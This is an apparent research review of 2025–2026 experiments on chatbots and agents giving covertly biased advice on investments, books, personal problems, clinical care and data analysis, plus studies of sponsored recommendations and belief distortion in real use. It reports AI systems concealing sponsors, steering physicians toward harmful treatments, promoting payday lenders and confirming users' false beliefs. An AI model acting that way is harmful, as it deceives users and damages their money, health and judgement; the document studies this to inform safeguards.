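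When professionals promoted the worse fund, 38% of investors chose correctly, which is not significantly different from the chatbots' result. The evidence that professionals were more persuasive than lay advisers is weak, because the group was small. Investors also knew they were talking to a registered financial adviser, so the title, as well as the advisers' skill, may have persuaded them. The safest reading is that a cheap chatbot with short instructions misled investors about as effectively as professionals did, and more effectively than lay advisers.

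The researchers then examined the conversations to find out why the chatbots were more successful. Conversation length did not explain it, since investors sent similar numbers of messages to chatbots and humans. The arguments were also broadly similar. Chatbots used the fees as an argument in 91% of conversations and human advisers in 81%. Humans more often used other arguments, such as the funds' returns, although both funds followed the same index. Neither these differences nor standard measures of writing style explained the chatbots' greater success.

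The persuasiveness of the advice did seem to explain most of the difference between chatbots and humans. GPT-5 mini read each conversation, without being told whether the adviser was human, and rated the advice for persuasiveness from 1 to 9. The chatbots averaged 6.2 and the humans 4.7. Each extra point was associated with a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance that the investor chose the promoted fund, so the 1.5-point difference would correspond to about 10 percentage points of the 12-point gap in this analysis.

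This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice and may have rated its own style higher. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the ratings with Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from another developer. That makes simple self-preference less likely, but both models may give higher ratings to the polished prose that language models tend to write. The rating models also saw the investors' replies. They were instructed to ignore whether an investor seemed convinced, but this may still have affected their ratings.

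Even a perfect score would not show that persuasive wording caused the choices, because the researchers did not vary the wording while keeping everything else the same. When they also accounted for writing style, a gap of 6 percentage points remained. Investors knew whether they were talking to an AI, so some may have followed the chatbot because they thought a machine would be better with numbers. In Musso and Kappes's experiments, people gave the same weight to investment advice from a human as from an AI, which is some evidence against this explanation. A better test would give investors identical advice, telling some that it came from a human and others that it came from an AI.

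### Sponsored books in a chat window

Salvi and colleagues studied a more everyday choice: picking a book. In January and February 2026, 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each picked one title from a catalogue of 5,495 real books and expected to receive it afterwards. A random fifth of the books each person saw were sponsored.

Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed the sponsored books first without marking them. The others described what they wanted to a chatbot, which ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and suggested five books at a time. The researchers tested four versions of it:

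- **Placement:** the chatbot showed the sponsored book first but gave every book its original description.
- **Persuasion:** the chatbot wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to push people strongly towards the sponsored book and never to reveal this.
- **Persuasion with disclosure:** the chatbot had the same goal, but participants received a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those carried a "Sponsored" label.
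- **Hidden persuasion:** the chatbot also had to avoid raising suspicion, for instance by making all descriptions about equally long.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing bias | Kept the book instead of $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% |
| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Persuasion with disclosure | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.7% |
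| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% |

Someone picking at random would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time. Neither the search page nor placement in the chat moved people far from that rate, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The chat format therefore mattered little by itself. Most of the influence came from what the chatbot wrote about the books. The five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

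In the ordinary persuasion version, the chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book and gave it a description 67 words longer than the others on average. It often linked the book to tastes the person had mentioned. It also attached warnings to the alternatives or described them in a few flat words. Of these tactics, the warnings and flat descriptions were most strongly associated with people choosing the sponsored book. But the chatbot chose its tactics in response to each conversation, so this association may partly reflect which readers were easier to persuade. Praise was so common that the researchers could not tell how much it contributed.

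Demonstrably false claims were rare, so a check for false statements would have caught very little of the steering. A chatbot can turn a reader away from a good book without lying, by giving an accurate but dull description of it.

### Labels and noticing

With the warning and the labels, sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the change was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a 15-percentage-point reduction to a 4-point increase, so a modest benefit remains possible, as with the bank's bonus. This comparison is also weaker than the others because people in the disclosure condition took part about two weeks later, in a second study.

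This disclosure was much more specific than the one about the bank, because it marked the exact books that the chatbot was promoting. Its small effect suggests that vagueness was not the only problem in the investment experiment. But readers had less reason than investors to resist the recommendations, because they could still like a book that somebody had paid to promote, whereas an investor who follows a bad recommendation loses money.

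Only 40% of people in the disclosure condition said they noticed any bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot described the books. Some may have thought that openly labelled promotion does not count as bias.

People who notice the steering may still be swayed by it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. About 61% noticed that it was trying to influence them, and the effect on them was smaller than on the others but still significant. The researchers had told the assistant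 not to lie, so participants who noticed the steering may have considered its arguments sound.

Hidden persuasion in the book experiment had a smaller effect than open salesmanship, with 40.7% of people choosing a sponsored book. That was still about 14 percentage points more than with placement alone, and people reported bias hardly more often than they did on the search page. A company worried about its reputation might therefore prefer hidden persuasion.

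### Is a sponsored book a worse choice?

The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, but persuasion could still hurt readers by steering them from the book they would have liked best to one that suited them less. The researchers found no such loss when they offered people $1 in place of their book. With the ordinary persuasion version, the true share of people who kept their book could be anywhere from 5 percentage points lower to 14 points higher than with the search page. A large loss therefore seems unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one.

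A loss is hard to detect when people place little value on what they have chosen. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, but in every condition more than 60% of participants preferred a dollar to their chosen book. In a pilot, almost everyone took the money when the offer was $2. Most participants evidently did not care much which book they got, and they might resist a sales pitch more when choosing something they badly want.

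The fall in the share of people who kept their book after learning about the experiment is also weak evidence of harm. The share fell by 5.0 percentage points in the disclosure condition, nearly the same as in the other persuasion conditions, even though participants in that condition had seen all along which books were sponsored. So learning about the sponsorship cannot fully explain the fall. Hearing that the experiment was about manipulation may have put some people off their books.

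On this evidence, a sponsored book was not a worse choice for the average participant. The chatbot concealed its commercial purpose in two of the persuasion conditions, which counts as process harm under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but the experiment does not establish outcome harm. Real sponsorship is not random. A seller with a high profit margin can afford to pay more for promotion, and some of that margin may come from overcharging. But a seller may also pay to reach the people who would like the product most.

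### Stakes, realism and the measure of harm

The investment experiment measured harm clearly, but the harm was tiny. For the investor who paid in 40 units, choosing the wrong fund cost 18 units on average, or about 4.5 pence. The average loss was at most about 9 pence, whatever amount an investor put in. Participants therefore had little reason to check the advice, and people with their savings at stake might take more care. Roberts found no such effect of higher stakes, but those participants were also risking only prize money.

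In real life, the same kind of mistake can cost far more because fees add up. If two funds hold the same shares and one charges half a percentage point more each year, an investor who stays in the more expensive fund for 30 years ends up with about 14% less. On a pension that would otherwise be worth £200,000, that is roughly £28,000.

The book experiment is closer to ordinary shopping because participants searched a large catalogue for something they wanted and could keep asking for more suggestions. A logistical problem eventually led the researchers to pay participants the price of the books instead, but this could not have affected the choices, since nobody knew about it at the time. Participants in the investment experiment, unlike real investors, could not change the amount after seeing the fees, look for a third fund or ask another chatbot. Both experiments tested a single session,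 so neither shows what happens after a chatbot has given someone good advice for months, or after a customer discovers that its advice was bad.

The percentages from the two experiments also shouldn't be compared as rates of harm. In the investment experiment, 34% of investors chose correctly, and the other 66% chose a fund that was certain to pay them less. But some of the 61% of readers who chose a sponsored book had found one they would enjoy, so that figure measures the chatbot's influence.

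*The price of advice* (Zac and Gal, 2025) used a measure somewhere between the two, the amount people spent. In a laboratory experiment, 265 participants had €15 to buy clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. Some used an ordinary search and others used a chatbot. People whose version of ChatGPT was instructed to steer them towards more expensive products spent over €1 more on average than those who searched by themselves, and the products they bought had no better customer ratings. However, ratings are a rough guide to quality, and a more expensive T-shirt with the same rating may still fit better or last longer.

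Zac and Gal also found that people spent more with the ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which had no instructions to promote anything, than with Amazon's own search. They attribute this partly to the chatbots' tendency to recommend well-known brands, whereas Amazon's search favours bestsellers. Chatbot users spent more despite reporting less trust than search users and finding the task harder.

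## Do people also follow biased advice on personal, health and professional decisions?

People also ask AI systems how to handle a quarrel, treat a patient or analyse data. In experiments published in 2026, biased advisers swayed all three kinds of decision. This did not always make the decisions worse, because in one experiment the adviser argued for one of two reasonable options.

### Purchases and personal problems

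Sabour and colleagues published the final version of their experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026. Azra Bihorac describes it in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). About half of the 233 participants considered purchases: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothing platform. The others considered how to deal with low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario had one optimal and three inferior options, which participants rated before and after talking to a chatbot for at least ten turns. Each participant completed three scenarios, for a total of 699 observations.

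Each participant talked to one of three chatbots. The first was neutral. The second had a hidden objective. Its instructions gave it 100 points if the user came to favour one particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and none for the best one. The third had the same objective and a set of established influence tactics. All three had a personality profile of the participant, so the experiment can't show how much the profiles contributed.

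Participants' odds of preferring the inferior option were roughly 5 to 8 times as high with the two misaligned chatbots as with the neutral one. The share of such preferences rose by up to 38 percentage points in the financial scenarios and up to 20 in the emotional ones.

Odds are easy to misread. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported in *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* that participants chose unfavourable options five to eight times more often. If 10% of people prefer the inferior option after talking to a neutral adviser, the odds are 10 to 90. Eight times those odds is 80 to 90, which means that 47% prefer it. That is a rise of 37 percentage points, but less than five times as many people.

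Most participants called their adviser helpful, whichever one they had talked to:

| Adviser | Financial scenarios | Emotional scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| Hidden objective | 86.8% | 86.5% |
| Hidden objective and influence tactics | 78.9% | 75.6% |

Each of these groups had only about 40 people, so some of the differences may be chance. Participants could also have good reasons to call a biased adviser helpful, such as that it had explained the options clearly or that they had ignored its recommendation. Still, a company that only asked users whether the advice was helpful would have found little wrong with either misaligned chatbot. Bihorac makes the same point about hospitals that measure clinicians' satisfaction with an AI system.

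The influence tactics did not reliably strengthen the effect. In the financial scenarios, the odds rose about eightfold with the tactics and fivefold without them, but in the emotional scenarios the two chatbots were almost equally effective. One likely reason is that a language model given a goal can produce persuasive arguments without being told which to use. Greubel and colleagues' chatbot misled investors even though its instructions contained no sales arguments. Another is that the groups were too small to reveal a moderate extra effect. The tactics may still help, but the result shows that a company can shift people's preferences without expertise in psychology.

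Because the choices were hypothetical, agreeing with the chatbot had no real consequences for participants. They also had to judge the options by the constraints in the scenario instead of their own needs, and they may have held weaker opinions than they would about a real quarrel. The change in the paper's title reflects some of this. The 2025 title referred to AI-driven manipulation of decision-making, while the published title is *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*.

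### Policy, finance and health in three countries

Google DeepMind's nine studies, published in March 2026, were much larger and included decisions with real consequences. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of the company's own models, on questions about public policy, finance and health.

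Participants first stated their belief about a question on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with the chatbot for at least five exchanges, while a control group read information cards. Afterwards, everyone stated their belief again and took two tests of whether they would act on it, first by committing in principle and then by committing money.

In both conditions, the chatbot argued for one side and hid that this was its goal. In the explicit condition, it had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. In the non-explicit condition, it had no such instructions and was not supposed to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. The non-explicit condition is closer to the sponsored chatbots in the flight and book experiments.

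The chatbot produced manipulative messages when instructed to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The control group's cards also presented one outcome more favourably than the other, so the comparison measures only the chatbot's effect beyond that of the cards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cards move people's average belief from 50 to 60 and the chatbot moves it from 50 to 65. The measured effect is then 5 points, although the average belief of people who talked to the chatbot moved by 15.

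The studies therefore compare the effect of a biased conversation with that of biased reading material. This is the right comparison for deciding whether chatbots are more dangerous than leaflets, but it probably understates how much a biased chatbot influences someone who would otherwise have read balanced information or nothing.

The results differed between the three domains and differed significantly between the countries. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should test a model in the high-stakes settings where people are likely to use it. A chatbot that fails to change people's minds about a policy might still influence what they do with their money. The researchers also conclude that results from one region may not hold in another. This also applies to Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, which included only readers in the United States.

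The differences between countries are hard to explain because the researchers adapted the tasks slightly for each country, and crowd workers in India may differ from those in Britain in education, income or experience with chatbots. A difference between the samples may therefore not reflect a difference between the national populations.

### Why manipulative cues did not predict success

Akbulut and colleagues also found that how often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much participants changed. Developers therefore can't reliably estimate a model's influence before release by counting the cues in its messages, and still need experiments on people.

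One explanation is that much of a model's persuasiveness comes from honest content. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and coauthors in which models persuaded people mainly through how rich in facts their answers were, while tailoring answers to the person had only small effects. A model that fills its messages with appeals to guilt or false urgency has less room for facts. Some people may also recognise these tactics and become more resistant.

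Manipulative cues could also seem useless even if they worked. If the model used them only after honest arguments had failed, they would be most common in conversations with the most stubborn people. Comparing the two chatbot conditions largely avoids this problem, because the researchers wrote the instructions before the conversations began.

This finding fits Sabour and colleagues' result that influence tactics added little, and the book experiment, where false claims were rare. In all three cases, the adviser's objective seems to matter more than whether it uses recognisable tricks.

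### Physicians with a harmful adviser

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested whether professionals resist bad advice in their own field. The participants were 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain injuries and similar conditions. They made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment in anonymised cases, with help from an AI system.

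Each physician used the same model in two conditions without knowing that the conditions differed. The researchers instructed the model to steer the physician towards the correct options in one condition and towards harmful options in the other. A panel of experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful, so the researchers could judge the physicians' decisions more confidently than Salvi and colleagues could judge the choice of a book.

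| Result | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The remaining decisions were neither correct nor the harmful ones that the AI was promoting. Clinical experience offered no clear protection.

The difference of 47 percentage points in harmful decisions probably exaggerates how much worse the physicians did than they would have done alone. Both conditions involved steering, and unaided physicians would probably have made harmful decisions more than 2% of the time. Yet an unaided rate anywhere near 49% is hard to believe among specialists in the field.

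The decisions also followed one another within a case. Once a physician had accepted a wrong diagnosis, a harmful treatment may have looked reasonable, so some of the harmful decisions may have had a single cause. There were also no real patients, whom a physician on a ward could examine again or discuss with a colleague, although one in a hurry might do neither.

### Analysts and a coin flip

Professionals also use AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The company, which develops the Claude models, tested this assumption in a trial published in October 2026. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of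 cause and effect, analysed data with the company's coding agent, Claude Code.

The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end a service that gave farms advice. The board wanted it to raise productivity by about 3% to 4%, but left open how to measure this. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the five decisions and the two options for each:

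| Decision | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences | Compare how their productivity changed |
| Which farms to cover | All members | Only farms using the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | All equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Expand it |

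Experts could defend either option, but the choice can change the answer. In an invented example, a cooperative has one large farm that produces 80% of the crop and four small farms that produce 5% each. The service raises productivity by 1% on the large farm and by 7% on each small one. If all farms count equally, the average gain is (1 + 4 × 7) / 5 = 5.8%, well above the board's threshold. If farms are weighted by production, the average gain is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 7 = 2.2%, which is below it.

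Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent had to make the best honest case for that option but, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), it was to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

On the first four decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had made no difference. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

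Many analysts probably got their opinion from the agent. KIberblick reports that in 77% of these decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39% of them, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

The agent could also change opinions analysts already held. When an analyst had taken a side and the agent disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) ("AI quietly leads experts astray") adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, with 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts. The analysts were also new to farming,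 and people who knew the cooperative's business might have had firmer views.

### The uncertain effect on the final recommendation

The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation if the agent favoured it, but the result was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The true effect, calculated from these figures, could be anywhere from about zero to 35 points.

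One reason may be that the earlier decisions had left less room for influence. An analyst who has estimated a gain of 8% can hardly recommend ending the service, whatever the agent says. In an additional analysis, the coin flips predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This suggests the agent influenced the recommendation mainly through the choice of methods. But Herdağdelen and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests.

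The researchers registered their planned tests only after the first 17 participants had started, which gave them slightly more room to choose an analysis that suited the data. This hardly matters for an effect of 72 points, but it is another reason to be cautious about the final recommendation.

The trial shows that the analysts let the agent settle the decision. It does not show that they chose worse, because both options were defensible and the agent argued honestly. Following the agent may even have been sensible, since an analyst loses little by accepting a competent assistant's suggestion when two methods are about equally good.

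Deference becomes a problem when someone benefits from the result. A company that sells farm advice could set an agent to favor whichever defensible methods make the advice look effective. Each step would pass a check for errors, but the board would still get a biased answer. Even without a hidden objective, many analysts using the same agent could reach the same conclusion because it tends to make the same choices. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it any preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

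### The analysts who worked without AI

The agent may also have improved the analyses in other ways. 凤凰网 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who worked with it, so this comparison was not randomised. A second article on the Chinese site, *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) ("A real-life mental seal!"), reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, 11 of whom chose to work without AI. People who turn down an AI agent may differ from those who accept one in coding skill, patience or working habits, and any such difference could explain part of the gap.

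The group also had only 11 people, so 55% means six flawed analyses, and the true rate for analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. The agent may well prevent errors, but only a trial that randomly assigned analysts to work with or without it could show how many.

Analysts have good reason to trust an agent that writes correct code, because the code shows that it is competent. But users may then also trust it on questions of judgement, where competence doesn't guarantee that it shares their aims.

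### What people notice

These experiments measured awareness in different ways. Sabour and colleagues found that most people called the misaligned advisers helpful, although some participants mentioned a possible ulterior motive without being asked. Akbulut and colleagues' finding about manipulative cues is less direct evidence, but it suggests that people cannot judge an adviser's influence on them by how manipulative it sounds.

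In Anthropic's trial, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their explanations often left out the agent's role. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer, and more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports that six analysts guessed that the trial was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected that the agent's preferences were assigned at random.

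The evidence doesn't fully support Wright's conclusion that the analysts passed off the agent's reasoning as their own "apparently completely unconsciously". Someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally give reasons for it, not say who suggested it. An analyst may also have already known the standard arguments for a method, although this can't explain the nearly identical wording. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along.

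Nobody discovered the coin flips, which is also unsurprising. The agent gave honest arguments for reasonable options, so its advice contained no revealing mistakes. The physicians had a better chance of noticing a problem, because the harmful options were wrong by their own professional standards. But 141 of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the harmful adviser reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

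Most of the physicians who noticed something unusual therefore did not report suspecting an aim behind it. They may have taken the bad advice for ordinary errors. Someone who thinks an adviser has made a mistake may reject that one answer and keep trusting the rest, while someone who suspects a hidden objective has a reason to check everything.

The studies by Sabour, Akbulut, Herdağdelen and their colleagues show that people can follow a biased adviser without recognising its bias, and that their own accounts are a poor measure of its influence. They do not show that people are incapable of noticing the bias, because participants received their advisers from researchers and had no particular reason to expect a hidden aim. A customer may already suspect that a shop's chatbot is designed to sell them something. But suspicion may not be enough to prevent influence, since the assistant in Werner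 and colleagues' shopping experiment still influenced people who noticed the attempt to influence them.

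## When does such advice harm users, and how often does it happen in ordinary use?

Biased advice is most likely to harm users when the adviser's aim conflicts with theirs, they cannot check the advice, bad results appear late or never, and they have no independent source to consult. Researchers created such conditions on purpose in most of the experiments so far, so the results cannot show how often people meet them. There is less evidence from ordinary use. It shows that chatbot conversations occasionally distort people's beliefs and actions, but not how much money users lose to assistants that favour a sponsor.

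### Conflicting aims and the break-even point

The fund experiment shows why the adviser's aim matters so much. Greubel and colleagues found that the neutral chatbot raised the share of correct choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 when it promoted the worse one. If it promotes the better fund with probability *p*, access to it changes the share of correct choices by

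23.6 × *p* − 29.3 × (1 − *p*)

points. This is zero when *p* = 29.3 / (23.6 + 29.3) = 0.55, so access to the chatbot raises correct choices only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

The calculation assumes that investors would otherwise decide alone, that they would respond to a chatbot in real life as they did in the experiment, and that every wrong choice is equally bad. Given the group sizes, the true break-even point could be anywhere from about 43% to 67%.

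It also assumes that the chatbot is right equally often for every kind of investor, but some investors need a much more accurate chatbot than others to benefit. Among people better off with Fund A, 28% chose correctly without advice, 16% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund and at least 74% when it promoted the better one. They would gain from a chatbot that was right only about a fifth of the time. Among people better off with Fund B, the corresponding shares were 88%, 48% and 95%, so they would need a chatbot that was right about 84% of the time.

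A seller that promotes the same product to everyone can be right more than half the time and still do no good overall. For example, Fund B is the right choice for 57% of the investors in the sample, but most of them choose it anyway. If a bank promoted Fund B to everyone, correct choices would rise by about 7 points among these investors and fall by about 12 among the rest. Overall, correct choices would fall by about one point, which is well within the margin of error.

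A conflict of aims does not always cause a loss. In the book experiment, the chatbot steered many readers towards sponsored titles, but they were no more willing than other readers to swap their book for a dollar.

### Checking the advice

Users can sometimes avoid a biased recommendation by first asking for a neutral comparison table. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in which an assistant can recommend a cheap flight or an expensive sponsored one. When the simulated user asked for a table first, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten models that anyone can download, and from 53% to zero across two OpenAI models.

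Asking for a table of prices probably works because the models rarely misstate facts, and the expensive flight is hard to recommend once both prices are shown. In the original test, Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers.

This suggests that AI literacy can protect people, at least those who know what to ask for. But the test involved no human users, and the two flights differed mainly in price. A table cannot show flights the website leaves out, and a provider could instruct its assistant not to make a table. A table would also have done little for the analysts in Anthropic's trial, because both of their options were reasonable and a comparison would have revealed no mistake.

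Knowing a subject has protected people from harmful advice less than one might expect. Physicians followed harmful advice in their own field, and investors who knew more about finance did only slightly better when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Knowledge helps only if people use it to check a recommendation, and most investors sent the chatbot only one message. Regularly asking for the figures may protect people more than a good education in finance, but these studies did not compare the two.

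### Late results and independent sources

People can abandon a bad adviser once they see that its advice has left them worse off, but with a fund that charges slightly too much, this may take decades. Even quick results may not be enough, because to recognise bad advice, users need to know how they would have done without it. The drivers in the route experiment learned their own travel time after every trip but not the times on other routes, and many kept following advice that saved them no time.

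Users can get that comparison from an independent source. Maier, Sopa and colleagues expect price-comparison websites to limit the harm from sponsored recommendations, since a traveller can find the cheaper flight there in seconds. That is plausible for flights, but they did not test it, and few comparison sites cover advice on quarrels or statistical methods.

Checking advice with a second AI system is a weaker safeguard than it seems. Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, as Anthropic's coding agent did, so a second copy will usually agree with the first. Even systems from different developers may rely on the same web pages.

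A robot in the room may be harder to question than a chatbot, but the evidence is mixed. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people in healthcare trusted a physical robot more than a tablet and were more likely to follow its instructions. Other studies found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version or a smart speaker. In one of these, people trusted the robot more in later sessions, which a single laboratory visit would not have shown.

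### A study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of ordinary use, by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group. The researchers examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise groups of similar ones.

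Researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false or act against their own values. They then searched for signs that this had happened, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs of distorted beliefs | 0.048% | 2,100 |
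| Signs of distorted actions | 0.018% | 5,600 |

The researchers use the example of a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the last two rates, about 48,000 of those conversations would show signs of distorted beliefs and about 18,000 would show signs of distorted actions.

In the cases of distorted action, users had typically sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude drafted. Some immediately regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users with distorted beliefs mostly did not express regret. Some came to believe in elaborate conspiracies and, as a result, cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or sent confrontational messages.

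Users' ratings show the same difference, since people can mark down bad advice only once they recognise it. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their own values.

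Advice can harm users without any hidden objective behind it. In the study, users most often looked for confirmation of what they already thought, and Claude gave it. Outright fabrication was rare. Nothing in the study suggests that anyone stood to gain when a user sent an angry message or came to believe in a conspiracy.

Training for approval could still encourage this kind of agreement. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that score answers during Claude's training, using prompts designed to invite harmful agreement. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not substantially raise or lower the rate of such agreement.

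About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis. Conversations with users who seemed more vulnerable more often had the potential to distort the user's beliefs or actions, and more often showed signs of having done so. The same was true of users who were emotionally attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. But these users may also bring up riskier subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The study shows who is at higher risk, but not that vulnerability itself makes people easier to influence.

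The researchers think their rates of actual distortion are probably too low, because they saw each conversation in isolation and few people return to a chatbot to say that its advice went wrong. However, classification errors could make the rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one ordinary conversation in 5,000, this alone would produce a rate of 0.02%, almost half the reported rate for distorted beliefs. In validation tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but this does not rule out an error rate that small.

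The study also has no comparison group. Someone who already suspected their neighbours of spying might have become just as convinced without Claude. The rates may not apply to other assistants, which have different users and behave differently.

### How models respond to sponsorship

Claude shows no advertisements, so we cannot learn from those conversations what happens when a provider has a commercial interest. Wu and colleagues tested this directly, and most models favoured the sponsored flight. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers whose occupation or other details suggested they were well off, and to 49% of those who seemed poor. Paying more for the sponsored flight hurts wealthy travellers less, but they still get nothing for the extra money.

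The size of the commission had a less consistent effect than the cost to the user. A general request to favour sponsors is often enough, so a model may not need to be told how much commission the company earns.

In another test, customers asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. When models did this, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average and left out prices 21% of the time.

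A model that protects users in one respect may fail them in another. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight relatively rarely, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it concealed the sponsorship about 98% of the time. It was also the only model that almost never suggested payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, to customers in financial trouble. All the others did so in at least 60% of trials, although their instructions were to promote the lenders only when necessary for the user's benefit.

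Maier, Sopa and colleagues found the same with newer models. The ten downloadable models promoted a payday lender in 96% of trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials. The researchers doubt that AI literacy or comparison websites would help much. Someone who urgently needs money may not compare offers, and a comparison of payday lenders would still lead to a payday loan.

Instructions to put the customer first worked for many models but not all. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often, in many cases over 90% of the time, even when Wu and colleagues told them to act only in the customer's interest.

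The exact percentages should be treated with caution. In the repeated test, the rates for the ten downloadable models ranged from 17% to 81%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, compared with about 71% in the original study, perhaps because OpenAI had updated the model. A first attempt at the replication produced a rate of 4.7%, where the original results implied about 65%, because the model judging the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. The general finding held despite these problems, but it concerns what models do when told to favour sponsors, not how many companies tell them to.

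### Advertising and purchases in real assistants

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes how the main assistants handled advertising and shopping in May 2026, based on the companies' own documentation.

| Assistant | Advertising and shopping |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Sponsored units below answers for some users of the Free and Go plans |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some markets within the AI-written summary, chosen through Google's existing ad auctions |
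| Microsoft Copilot | Ads in its search and answer functions |
| Meta AI | A shopping mode, and personalised ads across Meta's apps |
| Perplexity | Product cards and a purchase function called Instant Buy |
| Claude | No ads, no paid product placements and no influence of advertisers on answers |

The ads are mostly labelled and separate from the answer. They are more like the placement version of the book experiment, which barely changed what people chose, than the versions in which the chatbot wrote the sales pitch. If the companies keep to these rules, the strongest effects in the experiments do not apply to the ads they now show. But an ad inside a summary is closer to the advice than one below it, and users cannot see whether a commercial interest has shaped the answer itself.

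OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks the ads reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue. Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 British retail investors in which 43% said they would use AI when deciding where to invest.

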